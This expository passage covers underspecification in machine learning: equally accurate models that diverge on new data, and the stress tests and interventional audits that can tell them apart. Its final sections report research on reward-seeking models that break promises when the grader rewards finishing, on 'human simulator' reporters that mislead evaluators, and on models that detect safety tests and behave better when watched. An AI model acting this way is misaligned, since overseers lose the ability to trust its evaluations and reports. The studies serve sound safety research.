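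Assurance 2.0 conflicts with the threshold rule on one point, because it lets assessors accept a remaining doubt only if they have shown that the risk is negligible. A 6% chance that the model reports pneumonia in every patient is not negligible, so the developer who clears the 0.9 threshold would probably still fail this standard. On the graded view, that standard is too cautious if the stakes really are nine to one. But searching for doubts also makes the probabilities more accurate. The 30% pass rate describes checkpoints that rely on the scanner marks, and if the images contain a different shortcut that nobody has considered, the rate may be far too low and the 0.94 far too high.

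In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to part of an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events. They found the probabilities hard to justify, but trying to estimate them helped improve the argument.

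Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending that calculation for general use. It lowers confidence with every added claim, even when several claims support the same conclusion in different ways and should raise confidence, as when a checkpoint passes two independent stress tests. In 2020, Rushby raised a difficulty that a better formula would not remove. Assurance depends on engineers being able to list what could go wrong, and the opaque internal structure of machine-learned software makes that harder. Rushby suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running, which for the X-ray checkpoint would mean after it had begun to diagnose patients.

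## How much equally accurate models differ after deployment

In the X-ray example, eight of the 20 tied checkpoints would fail at the new hospital, but that number is made up. If real tied models nearly always behaved alike in deployment, it would matter little which one a developer picked. To find out how much they differ, researchers usually run one pipeline many times with different seeds, then test the resulting models on data that differ from the training data in some chosen way, as a stand-in for deployment.

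### Equal accuracy, different answers

On data from the training distribution, the choice of random seed often makes almost no difference to accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, and the best exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points. Their lead therefore came almost entirely from which images the first half contained, and a developer would gain almost no accuracy by choosing the top scorer. Jordan estimates that the variance of the networks' true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their test scores, which puts its standard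 deviation at roughly 0.03 points.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, can give less consistent results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the random seed moved a fine-tuned language model's score about twice as much as the benchmark's usual error bar would suggest. A larger validation set could separate some of the runs that look equally accurate.

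Models with the same accuracy can give different answers. Suppose a shop's sales stay at 100 for two days. A forecast of 99 then 101 has the same average error as a forecast of 101 then 99, but the first predicts growth and the second a decline. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 forecasting network designs on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly equal errors often forecast quite different paths, sometimes in opposite directions.

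### Fifteen hundred medical models

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often such differences would affect a patient. They trained 50 models for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds, and four network designs. The 50 models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Another 500 models, trained to compare sizes, brought the total to 1,500.

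Under the main test, all but two of the first 1,000 models tied with the best model in their group. That test is lenient because it counts two models as tied whenever the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlap. The ultrasound validation set has only 78 images, so a model with an error rate of about 20% could tie with one whose error rate was 5%. Many of the ties disappeared under a stricter paired test, like the one used for the X-ray checkpoints. With one of the designs, only 16% of the other models still tied with the best one in validation on abdominal CT scans, while 96% did on blood cells. The paired test is too strict here, because picking the best of 50 models exaggerates its lead on the images used to pick it. Even so, every group contained other models that tied with the best under this test.

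The share of images on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasounds. An image counts toward this share even if only one model differs from the other 49, so the 50% makes the disagreement sound worse than it is. Two randomly chosen ultrasound models disagreed on about 11% of the images, and two blood-cell models on about 0.4%. These rates are better estimates of how likely another seed would have been to change a patient's diagnosis. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so these results don't show how much the models would disagree at a new hospital.

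Lockfisch and colleagues also tested ensembles, which are groups of models that answer together. Each ensemble answered only when all its members agreed, and otherwise left the case to a doctor. For CT scans and a standard design called ResNet-50, two single models gave the same answer on 95.9% of images. When an ensemble of ten gave an answer, a second ensemble of ten gave the same one 97.5% of the time. The second figure is conservative because it counts the second ensemble's abstentions as disagreements. By this measure, ensembles agreed more often than single models in almost every group, though for two of the four designs they agreed slightly less often on ultrasounds. The ensembles were also right more often when they answered, but they answered less often. They could not catch mistakes that all their members shared, and there were a number of those on the chest X-rays.

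Abstention would help the X-ray developer a good deal. If the developer ships five of the 20 checkpoints, drawn at random, under the same rule, there is about a 95% chance that the ensemble includes both sound and shortcut checkpoints. If it does, the shortcut members would report pneumonia in every patient at the new hospital, so the ensemble could answer only when the sound members also reported pneumonia. If one patient in five is ill, it would abstain on at least three patients in four, after abstaining on only a small fraction of the archive images. The hospital would know on the first day that something was wrong, without any laboratory diagnoses. But if all 20 checkpoints relied on the marks, the ensemble would report pneumonia in every patient without abstaining.

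### Tied models on unfamiliar data

D'Amour and colleagues collected the best-known evidence that models that tie in validation diverge on new data. They begin with a simple epidemic model that helps explain why. It has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the average length $D$ of the illness. Early on, the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. Then $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ days fits the early data exactly as well as $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 4$ days. In the first case the epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population ill at once, and in the second with under 5%. In their simulations, some equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

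The researchers then looked for the same pattern in working systems, checking whether the spread on new data was large, whether validation scores failed to predict it, and whether it was more than noise. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives average accuracy on several sets of test images, with the standard deviation across copies. The corrupted images are from the benchmark's highest severity level, and ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

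| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

On pixelated images, the ResNets' accuracies varied more than 20 times as much as in validation, and validation scores did little to predict which copies would do well. The absolute spread was still modest, since one copy recognized perhaps 17% of heavily pixelated images and another 22%, both poor results. On ObjectNet, the copies again had nearly equal accuracy, although any two of the ResNets gave different answers on about half of the images.

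The medical cases are closer to the X-ray developer's situation. Ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs, which differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning, performed similarly on the four camera types in the training data but varied more on a fifth. There were only 287 images from the fifth camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the difference in spread was still statistically significant in a test that accounted for this ($p = 0.007$). Two of the models also gave risk estimates that were similarly reliable on the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. A parallel study of skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied across models within some skin types, but the variation looked like more than noise for only one type.

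Hospital routine, which created the shortcut in the X-ray example, also affected models that predict acute kidney injury from patients' records. Staff take most blood samples in the morning as part of a broad routine panel, and take extra samples from patients they are worried about. The time and content of a test are therefore related to a patient's risk, but that relationship could disappear when the routine changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on these records, using three network designs with five seeds each. They then changed the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts across the models. In one pair of models that differed only in the seed, one model's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and the decisions that flipped were mostly for different patients in each model.

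The largest collection was a set of 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from a person's genes. People tend to inherit neighboring genetic variants together, so a formula can use any one variant from a cluster and perform about equally well. Each formula used a different selection. The formulas performed similarly on British people, who supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 no relation. A standard method of selecting variants performed slightly better on the British group but had no advantage on the non-British group.

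The results on corrupted photographs probably exaggerate how much models would differ in an ordinary deployment, because researchers chose that test expecting models to fail. This is much less true of tests that use a new camera or a new group of patients. D'Amour and colleagues think their method understates the problem, because in most cases they varied only the seed and left many of developers' other arbitrary choices unchanged.

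### Two kinds of BERT

The widest gap between models with tied scores comes from a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same copy of BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. In validation, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples.

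A model can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where it gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across models. The models were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so most of the divergence came from one kind of sentence. A developer whose users never wrote such sentences might not notice which model they had.

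D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They trained it from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Validation scores again fell within about a point of one another, and they were almost unrelated to scores on McCoy and colleagues' test (rank correlation 0.07). The researchers also fine-tuned the same five copies into 100 models that judge how similar two sentences are. These models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

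The X-ray example assumes that tied models come in two distinct kinds, and there is some evidence that McCoy and colleagues' models do. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts Juneja and colleagues' finding that models that used some grammar and models that mostly ignored word order occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights. Two models of the same kind are connected by a path of intermediate weights that all perform well, but a path to the other kind passes through weights that perform badly. Even the best model in the better group got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so calling that group "sound" would be generous. A real developer may have to ask how far a model relies on sound features, and the share of models that count as sound then depends on where the developer draws the line.

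### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that validation predicts performance on new data very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and tested each on familiar and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points in many cases fell almost exactly on a straight line. Validation accuracy accounted for 99.5% of the variance in shifted accuracy for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a new collection of the same kind of photographs. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's settings, length of training or amount of data only moved it along the line.

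The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to identify which images contain a tumor. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The range remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model design, so part of it reflects differences between designs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

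A simple mathematical model helps explain both results. Miller and colleagues represent two classes of input as two round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. Deployment moves and stretches the clouds. If the direction of the move is unrelated to the classifier, the rescaled accuracies before and after deployment lie on a line, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses to separate the classes. If someone chooses the direction with a particular classifier in mind, the accuracies can fall far from the line. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed such a case in a simple network with random features. For any one such network, they could find a small shift that roughly tripled its error but barely affected another network that had scored just as well.

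Moving from the X-ray developer's old hospital to the new one breaks the link between scanner marks and pneumonia that eight of the checkpoints learned. The change is therefore not random, although nobody designed the new hospital to make a checkpoint fail.

Later critics questioned how widely the lines hold. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier studies could miss the opposite pattern because they had compared too narrow a range of models. They found real datasets where models that did better in validation did worse on shifted data. A developer who ships the top scorer in such a case is selecting for worse performance after the shift, as under structural mismatch. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many of the benchmarks that produce clear lines are unsuitable for studying shortcuts, because their shifts do not disrupt the shortcuts enough to hurt models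 that rely on them.

### Why both results can be right

A line through models of very different accuracy can fit superbly and still be useless for choosing among ties. Suppose a varied collection of models has accuracies on shifted data with a standard deviation of 15 points, and validation accuracy explains 99% of the variance. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of $15 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 1.5$ points. Now keep only a group of tied models, whose validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the slope of the line is about 1 and the scatter is the same as before, the share of the variance that validation explains falls to

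$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 0.004$$

or less than half a percent. The near-zero correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found among copies of one model are therefore compatible with the near-perfect ones that Miller and colleagues found across thousands of different models.

The size of the scatter matters to a developer. With a scatter of 1.5 points, validation can't identify the best of the tied models, but any of them is good enough. On Camelyon17, the choice among models with equal scores can determine whether the tool works.

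The most promising defense of relying on validation alone appeals to the general record of models chosen by their scores. That record is good where deployment differs from the training data in many small ways, as a newly collected set of similar photographs does. It offers much less support where deployment might break a particular correlation that always held in the training data. A new hospital can break such a correlation, so the record on photographs gives the X-ray developer little reason for confidence. Even where the record is good, the models may all be using a shortcut that happens to keep working.

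### Language models and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare two models by measuring how far apart their probabilities are. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this throughout training for models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), with five random seeds for each size. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they were before training.

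Developers seldom train a language model from scratch, so variation from fine-tuning matters more to most of them. This variation can be small on familiar data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that seemed to improve by 14 test items in 1,000 with more fine-tuning data. When its developers retrained it with three new random seeds, the average scores for the four amounts of data differed by at most one item, and the model's answers changed with the seed on only 6.2% of the items.

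Safety behavior can vary more. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless questions and answers, five times each with different seeds, and then gave them 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase differed between seeds. At the extreme, two models trained with the same recipe complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the models generate their answers. The runs also may not have had equal validation scores, so they are only roughly comparable to models that validation cannot tell apart.

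*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning seeds matter less than the starting model. The study tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, and changing the fine-tuning seed added a small amount of variation. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT models, which tended to have similar gender associations when they started from the same pretrained copy. A developer who fine-tunes one base model under 20 seeds may therefore see only a small part of the possible range, and the 20 models could agree because they all inherited the same shortcut.

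A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. During this training, the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the validation set. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models with similar validation accuracy could give very different scores when used for this training. Combining several reward models helped, and it helped more when they came from different original training runs than when only the fine-tuning seed differed. However, the language model could still learn to exploit errors that all the reward models shared.

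### Do larger models differ less?

Larger models sometimes agree with each other more, mostly when the extra size also makes them more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of one network, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. Some earlier theory had predicted that larger models would disagree more, because they can fit more complicated boundaries between classes.

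A more accurate model can still vary more between copies on unfamiliar data. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every set of images that D'Amour and colleagues used, and its copies varied less on pixelated images. But they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Fine-tuning can also be less stable for larger models. Jordan found little real variation in accuracy between runs of the smaller of two standard versions of BERT, but a significant amount between runs of the larger.

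None of this evidence comes from models as large as those that leading laboratories now deploy. In these studies, the largest language model trained from scratch under several seeds had 410 million parameters, and the largest fine-tuned repeatedly had 11 billion. Repeating a frontier model's full training run with another seed would be extremely expensive, so developers usually have one base model and can only guess how much a model trained with a different seed would have differed.

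## What stress tests can establish

If the X-ray developer erases the scanner marks from a film of a patient with pneumonia, a checkpoint that relies only on the marks will change its diagnosis, while one that relies only on the lungs will not. One edited film can therefore distinguish checkpoints that two million ordinary archive images could not. But a single edit rules out only some of the ways a model could go wrong.

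### Subgroups, shifted data and matched pairs

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. They use these tests to check explicit statements of how a model should behave, and a bad enough result would prove such a statement false.

A subgroup test splits ordinary test data by some property, such as patients' skin type, and compares the model's accuracy across the groups. It requires no new images, which makes it easy to run but limits what it can detect. If the X-ray developer splits the archive by scanner, age or sex, sound and shortcut checkpoints will get the same results in every group, because the patches and marks still appear together in each one.

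A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs from a new camera. Diagnosed films from the new hospital would make a good shifted test. But average accuracy alone wouldn't show why a checkpoint failed. It might do badly because of the marks, or because the new scanner produces darker images.

A contrastive test compares a model's answers to matched inputs that differ in one respect, so it can link a changed answer to a particular property. The developer could erase the marks from some films and paste them onto others. The test doesn't require a diagnosis, since editing the corner of a film can't change whether the patient has pneumonia. But erasing a mark may leave a dark rectangle unlike anything in the archive, and even a checkpoint that relies on the lungs might react to it. The developer can check for this by putting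 the same rectangle in a corner that never had marks.

### Which candidates have to disagree

If the developer blurs every film and all 20 checkpoints drop from 94% accuracy to about 85%, the result is a useful warning for a hospital with an old scanner. But it doesn't help the developer choose between checkpoints, because sound and shortcut checkpoints were equally likely to produce it. A test provides evidence about which of the tied models the developer has only if those models would perform differently on it.

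Running all 20 checkpoints on undiagnosed films is an easy way to look for such tests, but, as with an ensemble, it shows nothing if all 20 rely on the marks. A clear film with marks would still be a very informative test in that case, because a sound model would give a different answer, even though this pipeline never produced a sound model. So the developer should look for films where the possible accounts of what the chosen checkpoint relies on predict different answers, not just films where the 20 checkpoints disagree.

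Suppose patches and marks are the only properties that matter. Four simple rules then fit the archive perfectly:

| The checkpoint reports pneumonia when it detects | Film with patches but no marks | Film with marks but no patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| Marks | Healthy | Pneumonia |
| Either one | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Both together | Healthy | Healthy |

Erasing the marks from a film with patches rules out two of these rules but leaves "patches" and "either one". Every film at the new hospital has marks, so an "either one" checkpoint would report pneumonia in every patient there, while a "both together" checkpoint would work well. A developer who only erased marks could therefore accept the first and reject the second. Pasting marks onto a clear film avoids both mistakes.

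### Querying until the survivors agree

Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general procedure. By their theorem, no amount of observation removes the risk of error from rows that never occur, but interventions can fill those rows. The procedure, which they call interventional separation selection, works as follows:

1. Start with every candidate account that fits the observations.
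2. Find an intervention, within a cost limit, on which at least two remaining candidates predict different results. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Carry it out on the real system and record the result.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted something else.
5. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any of the survivors.

One way to measure how far an intervention departs from the observed case is to count the variables it changes. Khanzadeh and colleagues call the limit on this distance the radius.

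If the recorded results are exact, then when the procedure stops, every survivor is certain to agree with the real system on every intervention within the radius, including those nobody carried out. The true account always predicts the result correctly, so step 4 never discards it. All the survivors agree with one another, and the true account is one of them, so they all agree with it. Anyone can check the stopping condition by examining the survivors, without knowing which of them is true.

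Two edits are enough to tell the four X-ray rules apart. With yes-or-no results and $C$ candidates that all behave differently within the radius, any method needs at least $\log_2 C$ interventions in the worst case, which is ten for the 1,024 tables that are possible when ten rows are empty. The procedure would need at most 1,023, since every intervention eliminates at least one candidate. Finding the next intervention can be harder than carrying it out, because deciding whether any intervention within a given radius separates the remaining candidates is NP-complete (no known method solves all such problems efficiently). Limiting how many variables an intervention may change makes the search manageable.

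### Auditing networks that read digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the procedure on their three-digit pictures, in which hue tracked size. One digit is a pointer, which selects the digit on the left if it is below 5 and the digit on the right otherwise. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. The ordinary networks that disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of edits had learned to use hue. When one training digit in ten had a random hue, the disagreement rate fell to 3% with enough data.

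The researchers then audited 18 networks with a simpler internal layout, in which one unit carries the network's reading of each digit. The candidate explanations described how these units respond to shape and hue. For each query, the researchers edited a picture and used the network's output as the result, so nobody had to label the edited pictures. How a network responds to such features is close to what the X-ray developer wants to find out, but whether a feature is sound also depends on the hospital.

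Validation would have been a poor guide here. On pictures where hue always matched size, networks trained on such pictures scored 100%, while networks trained on pictures where hue was uninformative averaged 98.7%. A developer who chose the top scorer would have chosen a network that relies on hue.

Hue ran from 0 (green) to 1 (red), and the size of an edit was the change in a digit's hue. For the 15 networks that the candidates were designed to describe, certifying a radius of 0.5 took an average of 13.6 edits per picture, with a total size of 4.0. Random edits with the same stopping rule had a total size of 33.9. The candidates included the true account for 96% of the pictures. In all 1,728 runs on those pictures, the certificate was correct for every permitted edit, to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

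A certificate covers only edits within its radius. The assumption that the hue-reading networks use shape gave wrong predictions for only 6% of edits within a radius of 0.5, but for 32% within a radius of 1. An auditor who tried only small changes of color would have concluded that these networks were nearly sound.

In the other three networks, information about the pointer also reached the output by a second route that bypassed the pointer's unit. None of the candidates allowed for this route. They all implied that changing the unit directly could change which digit the network selected, but changing it had no effect. The procedure never tested this implication because the candidates agreed on it. With interventions on the unit allowed and a radius of 1, 97% of runs ended in a false certificate, and nothing in the run revealed the problem.

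Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. Random checks can find such errors because they don't depend on the candidates. If the surviving account is wrong about a fraction $\rho$ of interventions, it takes about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

random checks to catch the error with probability $1-\beta$. For an account that is wrong about 6% of interventions, 20 checks would catch the error about 71% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 50.

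The X-ray developer could make the same mistake with the four rules in the table. All four imply that a chest tube makes no difference to the diagnosis, so a developer choosing edits to tell them apart would have no reason to test a film with a chest tube. If the checkpoint does use chest tubes, the developer would draw a confident but false conclusion from the two edits. The certificate can therefore give the developer knowledge only if they have good reason to think the true account is on the list. A few dozen random edits provide some reason to think so, but a weaker one than the certainty of the proof might suggest.

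### How far a pass extends

Suppose the developer pastes marks onto 300 clear films, and the checkpoint never changes its diagnosis. If its true failure rate on such edits were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above about 1%. More generally, after $n$ tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 edits without a failure.

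This limit applies only to edits chosen in the same way, with these marks in this corner on films like these. If the 300 films came from 30 patients, they would count as fewer than 300 independent tests. The result doesn't show whether the model relies on chest tubes. Testing other properties one at a time helps, but a model may respond to combinations. For example, a checkpoint that used the marks only in films of patients lying down would pass every test of the marks on films of standing patients. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 20 single changes to test, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all.

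Success on one kind of stress test may also be weak evidence of success on another. Testing McCoy and colleagues' language models only on the five categories of sentence where they behaved alike would not have shown a developer which models would fail on the sixth. Likewise, passing a blur test should not raise confidence that a checkpoint ignores scanner marks. The Bayesian calculation in which two passes raised confidence to 94% depended on both tests targeting the marks.

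### Choosing models by their stress-test results

When a model is chosen for having the highest score on a stress test, that score tends to overstate its accuracy, as it does in validation, and more so when the test is small. Suppose all 20 checkpoints would get 80% of a large supply of test films right. If the checkpoints' errors are unrelated, the top scorer on a set of 50 films will get about 90% by luck.

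Retraining until a model passes causes a subtler problem, because a developer who keeps changing the seed will eventually get a pass even from a pipeline that rarely produces sound checkpoints. In the earlier example, every sound checkpoint passes the test, and so does one shortcut checkpoint in 20. A checkpoint that passes is about 97% likely to be sound if 60% of the pipeline's checkpoints are sound, but only about 17% likely if 1% are.

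The number of checkpoints that fail before one passes helps to tell these situations apart. If 60% of checkpoints were sound, fewer than one developer in 100 would see the first five all fail. If only 1% were sound, the first pass would take about 17 attempts on average. A developer who reports that pass but not the 16 failures before it leaves out some of the most important evidence.

Keeping a second stress test in reserve would help. If 5% of the shortcut checkpoints that passed the first test also passed the second, passing both would raise the 17% to about 80%. But if the developer also uses the second test to choose models, it becomes part of the pipeline. The models that pass every test are then a smaller set of tied models, which may still differ in ways that none of the tests covers.

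### Inputs that nobody can label

Sometimes an evaluator can describe an input that would separate two models but can't tell which model gives the right answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discussed this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it represents internally. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the security cameras will show, and another component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

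Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the predicting network represents about the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that answer. The two agree whenever the footage shows people the truth. But if, for example, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator would say the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would say it is still there.

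A stress test needs inputs like this, but evaluators who have only the footage would label it wrongly. Their label would count against the direct translator, so using the test to choose a model would make things worse. The X-ray developer doesn't face this problem, because a laboratory can diagnose pneumonia without looking at the film.

Evaluators could stage a theft themselves, so that they know the answer whatever the camera shows. This would expose a reporter that simulates someone who has seen only the footage, but not one that simulates an evaluator who knows about the staged theft. The second reporter would disagree with an honest one only in cases where the evaluator it simulates was mistaken.

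### Separating motives in language models

A similar difficulty affects reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a language model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This could produce a model that does what its developers intend or one that does whatever the grader appears to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking and compare a model that has it to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Developers usually fix such a shortcut by adding cases where it gives the wrong answer, but a model that predicts its grader well will score well on those cases too.

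To vary the information a model had about its grader, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model's behavior depends on what the grader rewards.

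The documents had to describe conflicting preferences for the grader and the users. In early trials, each copy's documents described only one party's preference, and the method could not identify whom a model had learned to please. A model that had learned to please users might still write in the grader's style because it inferred that users wanted the same thing. The researchers put the preferences in documents rather than in the prompt partly because a capable model might treat a statement in the prompt as a test.

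To check the method, researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training. They also tested two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2. A developer could easily overlook an effect as small as the second.

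They then applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
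|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the grader. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that this checkpoint was the more honest one. The gap between the conditions also widened during training on another task, in which the model could falsify a report.

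A large gap is good evidence of reward-seeking, but a small one does little to rule it out. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents had little effect. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so the conclusion about the original assumes that nothing else relevant changed. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on future models that can recognize that the information was implanted.

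### When a model can tell that it is a test

If a language model can detect that it is being tested, its behavior may depend on that. However many tests the developer runs, none of them records how the model responds to the same request in real use. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' terms, the rows for "the same request, but not a test" stay empty.

Current models can often tell evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Chinese AI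 models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found the same ability in several Chinese models.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behavior. Even when it does identify a test, its output may not show this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and deployment prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 often recognized evaluations and did not always mention it.

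The evidence about behavior is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

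*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hints at what the benchmark measures.

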